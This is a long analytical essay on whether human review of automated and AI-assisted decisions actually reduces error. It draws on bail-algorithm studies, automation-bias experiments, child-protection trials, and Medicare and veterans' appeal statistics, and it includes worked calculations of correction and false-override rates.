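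The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The report also recommends requiring organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Disclosure is especially important under the UK's new rules because people cannot ask for a review of an automated decision they don't know about. The government had two months to reply to the report. It had made no commitments when the deadline passed, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

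A stricter definition of "meaningful" reduces the incentive to add a nominal human, but someone still has to find out what reviewers actually do. Colorado avoids much of this problem because its trigger is the software's influence, so adding a clerk who agrees with the software doesn't stop the person from asking for a review. That reviewer must be trained, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Another solution is to require a human for every refusal, however much the software contributed. A Medicare pilot does this by leaving refusals of treatment to clinicians.

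California's trigger falls in between. An employer that adds a supervisor no longer relies "solely" on software, but may still rely on it "primarily". A more serious weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a scanner wrongly records that a warehouse worker was idle for an hour, a supervisor could find the idle hour in the record and approve the dismissal. The law allows the supervisor to interview witnesses or read the personnel file instead, but does not require it.

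### The case for review on request

Review on request helps only people who ask for it. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban still argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and pointed out that the EU already had one. American proposals at the time relied mostly on regulating whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban wanted the right in addition to such regulation.

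One advantage of reviewing decisions only when people object is that reviewers can spend their time on disputed cases. An agency with 10,000 hours of reviewers' time and 100,000 adverse decisions can give each file six minutes before the decision takes effect, which is enough to compare the software's answer with the file. If it waits and 5,000 people object, it can give each of them two hours, which is enough to telephone an employer, read medical records and listen to the person.

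People who object also bring facts that the software did not have. The woman in the MiDAS example who started work in March could have sent her weekly payslips, and a driver accused of fraud may be able to show that a passenger asked for the detour. A pre-decision reviewer who sees only the file would probably repeat the software's mistake in both cases. Lyons and colleagues describe research that distinguishes appeals over "faulty or incomplete" data from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse means telling people what to change to get a different result next time, such as paying off a debt, on the assumption that the decision was correct. Someone wrongly denied needs the appeal, and advice about recourse could lead them to fix something that was never wrong.

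Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 responses that companies, academics, public bodies and others submitted to a consultation on Australia's AI ethics principles. The respondents disagreed about what a right to contest involves, but they agreed that it protects individuals and expected it to work much as it does for human decisions. The researchers acknowledge that few of the people most affected by automated decisions were among the respondents.

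The argument depends on people knowing they can object, being able to do so, and having someone impartial hear them. *Goldberg* barred anyone involved in the original decision from hearing the appeal. The GDPR and the UK's new articles let the organisation review its own decision, and in Colorado it chooses the reviewer. Kaminski, in an article quoted by Lyons and colleagues, questions whether a company whose interests differ from its users' will give them a fair process. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations checking their own AI, does call for reviewers to be independent, have a manageable caseload and log each time they override the software. An outsider could use those logs to see whether objections ever succeed.

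Review after a decision takes effect also comes too late to prevent some losses. If a platform suspends a driver who earns £600 a week and takes three weeks to admit its mistake, she has lost £1,800, and neither the UK's new articles nor Colorado's Act expressly requires the platform to repay her. Legislators could avoid much of this harm by delaying the decision's effect to give people time to object, as New York City's welfare procedure did before *Goldberg*. An agency would then pay for reviews only in disputed cases, and people who objected in time would keep their income until someone had reviewed their case.

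## Whether review before a decision lowers error

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect helps people only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have run many experiments on people and software working together, but most concern a slightly different arrangement, in which a person decides with a machine's advice, such as a judge who receives a risk score before ruling on bail. A guaranteed reviewer instead confirms or changes a decision the software has already made.

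Researchers can test whether software improves judges' decisions by giving a score to some judges and withholding it from others. To test whether judges improve on the software's decisions, they also need to know how well the software would have done alone. The law often prevents them from letting it decide, so in several of the best studies they estimate its performance instead.

Software that is usually right is hard to improve on, even when review costs nothing. The reviewer in the first break-even example corrects half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions. If the software gets only 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong, that reviewer fixes 5 errors and introduces about 20.

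### People, software and the two together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

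When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both of them, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of one research team that used the same interface and equally accurate software for different tasks.

| Task | Software alone | People alone | People with the software's advice |
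|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

If we treat the software's advice as a decision and the participants as its reviewers, these figures limit how often they could have corrected wrong outputs and overturned correct ones. In the hotel task, they must have overturned at least 5% of the correct outputs, even if they corrected none of the wrong ones. If they corrected 20% of the wrong ones, they overturned about 13% of the correct ones. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the software's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the software.

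These averages are weaker evidence about wrongful denials than they seem. In more than 95% of the systems, people received advice and then made the decision themselves. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. The experiments also generally counted mistakes in both directions. A reviewer who sees only adverse decisions could reduce the number of people an agency wrongly refuses while making the agency less accurate overall.

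The experiments are also old for such a fast-changing technology, but a small recent study found the same pattern. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, 2025) tested a language model's advice on 95 people who were judging the quality of tutoring. They did better with the model than without it but worse than the model alone, and the experts among them overrode correct advice.

### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the correction rate. It is hard to isolate because people also accept wrong answers from colleagues. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) therefore showed experts identical wrong scores and told some that the score came from AI and others that it came from a person.

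*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher marked a piece of student work in their own subject. They saw a checklist of which parts of the answer were right and a suggested score of five out of ten. The suggestion was always wrong, because the work deserved either an eight or a two. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one.

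When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave final marks 22% further from the correct mark than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no detectable difference. For example, if the correct mark were eight and teachers raised a colleague's five to seven, a 22% larger error would mean raising the AI's five to about 6.8.

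This experiment resembles a guaranteed review more closely than most, since the teachers started from a finished score and could change it. Its result is discouraging because an overly harsh score corresponds to a wrongful denial, which a guaranteed reviewer is supposed to catch. But both groups may have moved a long way towards the correct mark, so the experiment shows only that the AI label made review worse, not that review was useless. It also could not measure how often reviewers override correct scores, because no teacher saw one. And unlike these teachers, a caseworker rarely has a checklist that makes the right answer easy to find.

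When asked about AI in general, the teachers rated it as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, and most did not want to use it. They still deferred to it when it was strict, apparently because they took strictness as a sign of ability. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to the greater ability and responsibility that teachers saw in the strict AI. An official who says she distrusts the software may therefore still let its refusals stand.

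Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who favoured automation. This is compatible with the result from Goulas and colleagues, who compared the effect of two labels on similar groups rather than comparing people with different attitudes. Beck and colleagues also found that participants made fewer corrections, and accepted more wrong suggestions, when they had to type in the right value to flag an error. Paying a bonus made no meaningful difference. In many offices, staff can confirm a refusal with a click but must write an explanation to overturn it, which could lower the correction rate even among conscientious staff.

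People can also follow a machine's advice for reasons unrelated to trust. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the software's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. Checking the output more carefully would not remove this effect, because the judge would still have that reason to follow it.

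### Outcomes that nobody observes

Reviewers can also trust the machine too little. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, one researcher described an experiment that gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone.

The experimenters could establish this because they knew which statements were true. In a bail case, the correct answer depends on what a defendant would do if released, and nobody finds out what a detained person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which outcomes anyone sees. It also affects refused loans and rejected job applications.

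Missing outcomes can badly distort a correction rate. Suppose a program recommends detaining 100 people and a judge releases 40 of them. Thirty stay out of trouble and ten commit crimes, so the judge has made 30 corrections and ten false overrides. The other 60 stay in jail, so there is no record of whether they would have offended. If none of them would have, the program was wrong about 90 people, of whom the judge released a third, and right about ten, all of whom the judge also released. If all 60 would have offended, the judge caught all 30 of the program's mistakes and overturned only 14% of its correct recommendations.

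An agency that reports only what happened to the people its reviewers released therefore hasn't reported a correction rate or a false override rate. It has counted the reviewers' successes and failures, but it doesn't know how many of each were possible.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where bail judges saw two risk scores, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges were legally required to consider only these risks. Because the judges made the decisions, this is evidence about people who decide with advice, but the researchers also compared the judges with the software alone.

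Angelova and colleagues first had to separate each judge's skill from her leniency, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them arrested again, even if she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the software does. They therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical version of the software that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. If the defendants the judge released misbehaved more often than those the software would have released, she was worse than the software at telling who was dangerous.

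The software would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Cases in the city reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For example, if a judge who releases 80% of low-scoring defendants has 10% of those released misbehave, and a judge who releases 90% has 11% misbehave, extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 12% for the whole low-score group. The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs.

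At the same release rate, the judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the software's. For every 1,000 people released, 24 more missed court or were arrested. Since the number of releases is fixed, the judges must also have detained about 24 more people who would have done neither. Review in this city seems to have increased both kinds of error.

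Judges varied widely around this average. About 90% did worse than the software when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% or so did better than the software. These judges were similar to the others in experience, politics and demographics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the software about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

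The stronger and weaker judges apparently differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge has and the software lacks. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

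These findings depend on the extrapolation. If the researchers had not used the random assignment and had only assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got similar results with several other methods of extrapolation. Results were also similar when they counted only violent crimes or only missed court dates, so it is unlikely that the judges did badly only because they cared about a different risk. The evidence is less conclusive about any particular judge.

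The same paper cites similar findings from outside the courts. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires, and radiologists did not become more accurate on average when they received an algorithm's predictions without information about the patient's circumstances.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had less favourable results for the software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial, covering 1,891 first arrests. The judge chose between cash bail, which a person must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on age and criminal history. The researchers could calculate the recommendation even when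 the judge did not see it.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 cases | 335 cases |
| Judge chose a signature bond instead | 195 (57%) | 162 (48%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 599 cases | 613 cases |
| Judge imposed cash bail instead | 89 (15%) | 70 (11%) |

The judge agreed with the software more often when shown its recommendations, but still rejected almost half of those for cash bail. Random assignment lets the researchers test whether the judge became more accurate, even though some outcomes are unobserved, because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to 600 out of 1,000 such people in one group and 620 out of 1,000 in the other, then the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on about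 20 fewer people in the second group, although the researchers could not identify them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. So the recommendations did not make this judge better. For a guaranteed reviewer, the relevant question is whether the judge was better than the recommendations.

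Review before a decision seems to lower error. A judge decided every case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have produced alone. Even at its best, the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. When the outcome is a new arrest, they prefer the judge if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. At lower ratios, they could not tell which was better.

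The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the same facts about each defendant, and it too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about the language models of 2026, which are far more capable. Llama 3 was also given only a dozen characteristics of each defendant and nothing from the hearing.

Software beat most judges in one place and lost to a judge in another, probably in part because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the software release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A system with a stricter cut-off will impose more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. A reviewer who mostly softens its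 decisions can then do some good without being better at judging individuals, and an agency could get some of the same benefit by changing the cut-off.

The software may also have been worse. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the trial's final report, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) note that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The final data covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the recommendation was available. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with recommendations were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference chance could easily explain. Time in jail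 before the case ended did not change either.

Griffin and colleagues' second explanation is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect reviewer could hardly have lowered the crime rate, and a trial that measured only crime would have shown little benefit from review. The reviewer could still have spared many people an unnecessary payment. Whether review appears to work can therefore depend on whether a trial measures wrongful denials or public safety.

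### Information that the software lacks

Child protection provides the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls about suspected child abuse and decide which families to investigate. The staff saw a risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Although they had not been told which scores were faulty, they were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong than when it was right, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They probably noticed that the score did not fit the call and the family's records.

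This was an accident rather than a randomised experiment. It shows that the screeners could tell some wrong scores from right ones, but not that their decisions were correct, because nobody sees everything that happens to a child whose family is never investigated.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) partly avoided that difficulty by using hospital records. They ran a randomised trial with a child-protection agency in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was only advice, and the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

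Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect also fell, by a statistically significant amount. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, so they must have chosen better which reports to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited with the score, compared with 6% without it.

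The teams did not investigate children with high scores more often. The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation, which the team had heard. A child with no history might score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the team to investigate. A child with a long history might score high even if the new complaint did not amount to abuse. The teams' notes suggest that seeing the score led them to talk more about what had changed in the family. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases.

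The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it directly shows only that the software helped people. To estimate whether people helped the software, Grimon and Mills compared the teams that had the score with a hypothetical program that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the program's favour, that the children it left alone would have come to no extra harm, even those a team had thought needed a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams still did slightly better than the program, but the difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and software together would outperform software alone, and the health data are consistent with that but do not prove it.

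*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors responded to high scores. Later reports are a weaker measure than injuries because they depend on who happens to see the child. In the Colorado trial, injuries fell without a significant fall in reports.

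Neither trial yields a correction rate or a false override rate, because the score was never a decision that someone could reverse. Together with the faulty scores, the trials suggest that a reviewer has a chance of beating good software when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. The bail judges show that having such information is not enough, since all of them could see the defendant's circumstances and most used what they saw badly.

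The staff's advantage may also shrink. The Colorado score left out the new allegation because the text of the calls never reached the state's servers. Language models can read such text, so if an agency fed the calls into its software, staff review would add less.

### Measuring reviewers where the facts already exist

The selective labels problem is worst for predictions. Many adverse decisions depend instead on existing facts, such as whether Marie Noon was disabled or whether a woman accused of fraud was working in January. An investigator can establish these facts as well after a refusal as after an approval. Agencies that decide benefit claims could therefore measure their reviewers' performance directly, which a bail court cannot do.

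One way to measure the correction rate and the false override rate would be to give reviewers a set of refusals that an investigator has already checked, without telling them which are wrong. The set would have to include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, unlike the scores in the Greek experiment. If the reviewers reversed 40 of 100 wrong refusals and 3 of 100 correct ones, the correction rate would be 40% and the false override rate 3%. With the costs in the first example, review would be worthwhile if the software was wrong in more than about 12% of its refusals.

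However, three false overrides in 100 could easily reflect a true rate as high as 8%, which would raise the break-even error rate to about 21%. An agency whose software errs in 15% of refusals could not tell from this test whether its reviewers were worth having. It would need to check several hundred more correct refusals to find out.

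## Whether appeals and second reviews lower error

Appeal records show how many people objected to a decision and how often a second official changed it. Critics and agencies both use the share of decisions changed, called the reversal rate, to argue about how often the first decision was wrong. The same records can make a system look reliable or alarming, depending on which decisions are included in the rate.

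### Reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Mathews*, one disability programme reversed 58.6% of the denials that people appealed again after reconsideration, but only 12.2% of all denials. About three-quarters of the reversals among all denials happened when the state agency reconsidered. Excluding those leaves an overall reversal rate of 3.3%.

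Officials reversed about 122 of every 1,000 denials, 89 at reconsideration and 33 at a later stage. If the 58.6% reversal rate describes the same group, those 33 reversals came from only about 56 people who appealed further.

The Court left early reversals out of the 3.3% because reconsideration typically took two months, while people who needed a hearing waited more than a year. That makes the 3.3% a reasonable measure of how many people won only after a long wait, but not of error, because people who got their benefits back after two months may also have lost them wrongly. The Court treated the 12.2% as the overall error rate, though even that figure includes only denials that someone contested and a later official changed.

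### Appeals in private Medicare plans

The same gap appears in recent figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage for older and disabled Americans. These plans require doctors to get approval before giving some treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of these denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9.3% of all denials.

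| What happened to the denial | Approximate number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 3,630,000 | 88.5% |
| Someone appealed and the insurer overturned it | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Someone appealed and the insurer upheld it | 90,000 | 2.2% |

Not all of these denials were automated. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures combine denials by AI with denials by people, so they cannot show how well the software performs. They do illustrate what appeal statistics can and cannot measure.

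The error rate for all denials depends on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong, so neither the 80.7% a critic could cite nor the 9.3% an insurer could cite establishes it. Assuming every appeal ended correctly, 9.3% of all denials were wrong if the unappealed ones were all correct. The figure rises to about 18% if a tenth of the unappealed denials were wrong, and to almost 98% if all of them were.

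The share of all denials that insurers reverse also depends on how many people appeal. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed between 6% and 7.5% of all denials. The share rose to 9.3% by 2024, mostly because more people appealed. An insurer could lower this share by making appeals harder, even if its decisions did not improve.

### Why reversals and errors differ

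Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) note in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, that people tend to appeal cases they are likely to win, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they lack a lawyer or the money, and an immigrant's decision to appeal may depend on whether she is in detention. The report also cites the study of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which found that errors were about as common in decisions that veterans did not appeal as in all decisions. The lack of an appeal was therefore little evidence that the Board had decided a case correctly.

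New evidence complicates these figures, as it did in *Mathews*. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked the necessary documents. In that case, the insurer could have correctly denied the request based on the documents it had, even though the patient needed the treatment. Veterans can also file a supplemental claim if they have new evidence. They filed 685,669 in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 50,102 in 2019, and about half have at least partly succeeded, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*. The law firm notes that lawyers generally cannot join a case until after the first decision, so much of the case is built afterward.

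Whether such a reversal counts as an error depends on whether one is assessing the official or the agency's procedure. An official may be right to refuse an incomplete file, but if the agency could easily have asked for the missing document, its procedure still caused a wrongful denial.

The second reviewer can also be wrong. Ho (2017) reports in *Does Peer Review Work?* that one Social Security judge in the San Francisco Bay Area granted 15% of claims in 2013 and another granted more than 90%. If both had similar cases and half of the claimants qualified, the first judge wrongly refused at least 35 of every 100 people and the second wrongly approved at least 40. These judges hear appeals from people whom a state agency has already refused, so both their reversals and their refusals to reverse must include some mistakes.

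A higher level of appeal does not necessarily correct this. *Reviewing Administrative Review* analyses nearly four million decisions from 2010 to 2014 by Social Security judges and the Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' work. Cases reach the judges at random, so a judge who refuses far more people than her colleagues is probably refusing more people who qualify. A good appeals body would reverse her refusals more often, but on average the Appeals Council did not distinguish between harsh and generous judges. The article attributes this partly to the Council's rules, which prevent it from reweighing all the facts but require it to reverse decisions over mistakes that made no difference to the result.

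The terms of the break-even formula can show how much the second reviewer matters. If *e* is now the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, and *d* and *f* are still the correction rate and the false override rate, then the reversal rate *r* is

*r* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

which rearranges to

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The 80.7% reversal rate in Medicare Advantage doesn't establish how many of the appealed denials were wrong. If insurers' reviewers overturn 90% of wrong denials and no correct ones, that rate means about 90% of the appealed denials were wrong. If they overturn 95% of wrong denials but also 60% of correct ones, perhaps because paying is cheaper than arguing, the same rate means only about 59% were wrong.

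### Randomly assigned review of veterans' decisions

Researchers can avoid the selection problem when chance, rather than the applicant, determines which cases get a second review. For almost 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected draft decisions for its lawyers to check. The selected cases were, on average, as strong as the others, so any later difference between the two groups would have come from the review.

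One reason may be that the reviewers objected to so few decisions. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers, who were the Board's own lawyers, had passed as free of error, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them (sent them back to the Board). Veterans chose which decisions to appeal, so this rate may not hold for all the decisions the reviewers passed.

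*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit office, GAO, describes how the review worked in later years. The lawyers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and they reported an error to the judge only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore the advice, and the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the decision. In the 2022 fiscal year, the lawyers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts (8.1%) under the Board's newer appeals procedure.

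Such a review might prevent few remands, as an invented example shows. Lawyers check 1,000 draft decisions and find errors in 80. Without the review, veterans would have appealed 100 of the decisions and the court would have remanded 75. If the 80 flagged decisions are no more likely than the rest to be remanded, correcting all of them prevents only six of the 75 remands. If judges act on half of the lawyers' advice, the review prevents three.

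Remands are an imperfect measure because a remand does not prove the Board denied a benefit to someone who qualified. About three-quarters of the Board's recorded reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanations, and the Board says the court rarely reverses it outright. Review might therefore have corrected some results without changing the remand rate, though the study contains no evidence that it did. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, said its talented lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been working to reduce errors.

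### Peer review among food inspectors

A second review had more effect when officials used it to find out why they disagreed. Ho ran a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and King County. Half of the food safety inspectors took part in peer review for about four months, while the other half worked as usual. One day a week, the participants visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then compared their results.

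The paired inspectors disagreed in 60% of inspections, although they saw the same kitchen at the same time. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the inspectors recorded different major violations even when they agreed about the risks to food. This suggests they often saw the same problem but read the health code differently. In weekly meetings, staff discussed the items that caused the most trouble, and the department wrote guidance and trained inspectors on them.

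Ho measured the effect using more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17% to 19% relative to the comparison group. Results also varied less from one inspector to another, though substantial differences remained. The department later extended peer review to all its food inspectors, with sessions every month or two.

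The trial is good evidence that peer review changed how inspectors worked and made their judgements more consistent, but weaker evidence that it reduced error. Inspectors recorded more violations, which count against the restaurant, and they could have become more consistent by all becoming too strict. An agency that used peer review for benefit refusals would need to check whether its staff had become more accurate or only harsher.

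In the veterans' study, Ho and colleagues tested whether review improved the decisions that the lawyers had checked. The Seattle trial instead tested whether peer review improved later inspections that nobody had checked. Peer review could therefore be worthwhile even if it corrected very little during the joint visit, because each inspector would apply what she had learned to hundreds of other restaurants.

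Bringing in another knowledgeable person is not always so effective. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a randomised trial at the US patent office in which outside experts advised patent examiners. The examiners searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant a patent at first. But the effects were substantially weaker, and the costs substantially higher, than the researchers had expected from earlier writing on the subject.

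### When an appeal improves later decisions

An appeal usually corrects a single case. It prevents other mistakes only if someone finds out what went wrong and changes how the agency decides. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that the reasons for remanding its judges' decisions stayed largely the same each year. Ho and colleagues recount in their 2021 report that the remands had not changed the judges' behaviour much.

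*Reviewing Administrative Review* proposes a way to find where an appeals process fails. If appeals restrain harsh judges, people should appeal those judges' refusals more often, reviewers should reverse them more often, and the judges should grant more claims after a reversal. If people rarely appeal even extreme decisions, the agency can review a random sample. If appeal reviewers cannot tell good decisions from bad ones, peer review may help. If judges ignore reversals, they may need training and feedback.

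A judge may become more careful after a reversal, but a program will keep giving the same answer in similar cases, however often reviewers overrule it, unless someone changes the program or its data. To know what to change, the agency needs to record why each reviewer disagreed.

| Why the reviewer changed the decision | What would prevent similar errors |
|---|---|
| The program applied the wrong rule | Correct the code and reopen other affected cases |
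| A database contained outdated information | Correct the record and find out why nobody had updated it |
| The person supplied a missing document | Ask for that document before refusing |
| The reviewer read an unclear rule differently | Clarify the rule and compare how reviewers apply it |
| Someone put another person's report in the file | Correct this case, and look for a wider filing problem |

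The Board of Veterans' Appeals has sometimes done this. In 2017 it analysed why the court kept sending back cases about one unusual kind of disability rating, then trained its judges to handle them differently. But Curda found that it had not analysed the underlying causes of remands in general, and that for about a year and a half between 2020 and 2022 it had not recorded the reasons for them, which officials blamed on a lack of staff. The most common error its own lawyers found was returning cases to the benefits office unnecessarily. Officials suspected that some judges were applying the rules of the old appeals procedure to cases under the new one, but had not formally studied whether they were.

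Records of successful appeals can help an agency find recurring faults, because an unusual number of reversals on one issue is a reason to investigate it. They are much less useful for finding faults that mainly affect people who don't appeal. If a program misreads the records of people with no fixed address, few of them may receive the refusal letter and appeal, so the agency may see no unusual pattern.

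### Measuring the error rate by random re-review

An agency could find such faults and estimate the true error rate by re-examining a random sample of all its refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed. The reviewers should decide each case before they see the first result, much as the Seattle inspectors scored each restaurant separately. Otherwise they might defer to it, as the Greek teachers did with the AI's harsh marks. They should also contact the person and look for missing facts. They would then record whether each refusal was right given the file and, separately, whether the person actually qualified.

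For example, regulators could estimate the errors that appeal statistics cannot show by having doctors review a random sample of 1,000 of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed in 2024. If the doctors found 150 wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 15%, plus or minus roughly two percentage points. That would mean about 540,000 wrong denials, give or take 80,000, which is more than the 380,000 that insurers overturned on appeal.

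Ho, Marcus and Ray note that simple random sampling can waste effort on types of case that rarely go wrong, and suggest drawing more from the types that seem risky. The agency then has to weight the results by each type's share of all cases. Suppose it issues 90,000 routine refusals and 10,000 that depend on disability records, and checks 500 of each. It finds 5 errors among the routine refusals and 100 among the others. Pooling the samples would give an error rate of 10.5%. Weighting the 1% error rate for routine refusals and the 20% rate for the others gives an overall estimate of about 2.9%.

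Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result even if the sample is perfect. If 100 of 2,000 refusals (5%) are wrong, reviewers who recognise 80% of wrong refusals will find 80 of them. If they also mislabel 5% of the 1,900 correct refusals, they will add 95 false errors and report a rate of 8.75%, almost twice the real one. The agency can correct for this with the same formula as before if it has tested its reviewers on cases with known answers. Here *e* is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5%, which is the true rate.

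The Board of Veterans' Appeals sampled enough cases to estimate its yearly accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points, but it counted only the undebatable errors its lawyers found. A lenient standard like this lowers *d*, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers recognise, so the reported error rate can be far too low however many cases they read.

The agency should sample approvals as well as refusals. If reviewers check only one kind of decision, officials can avoid criticism by making fewer decisions of that kind. In 1984 a federal court criticised a Social Security review programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", and suggested that the agency may have used the programme to make judges grant fewer claims.

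Even honest staff may change what they record once their records have consequences. When King County began displaying restaurant ratings to the public, it also hired independent observers, who noted risky food handling but did not report it to the restaurants. Ho and Elias found that the county's inspectors then recorded fewer critical violations, while the observers found no appreciable change in risky food handling. If the county had relied only on its inspectors' records, it would have concluded that restaurants had become safer.

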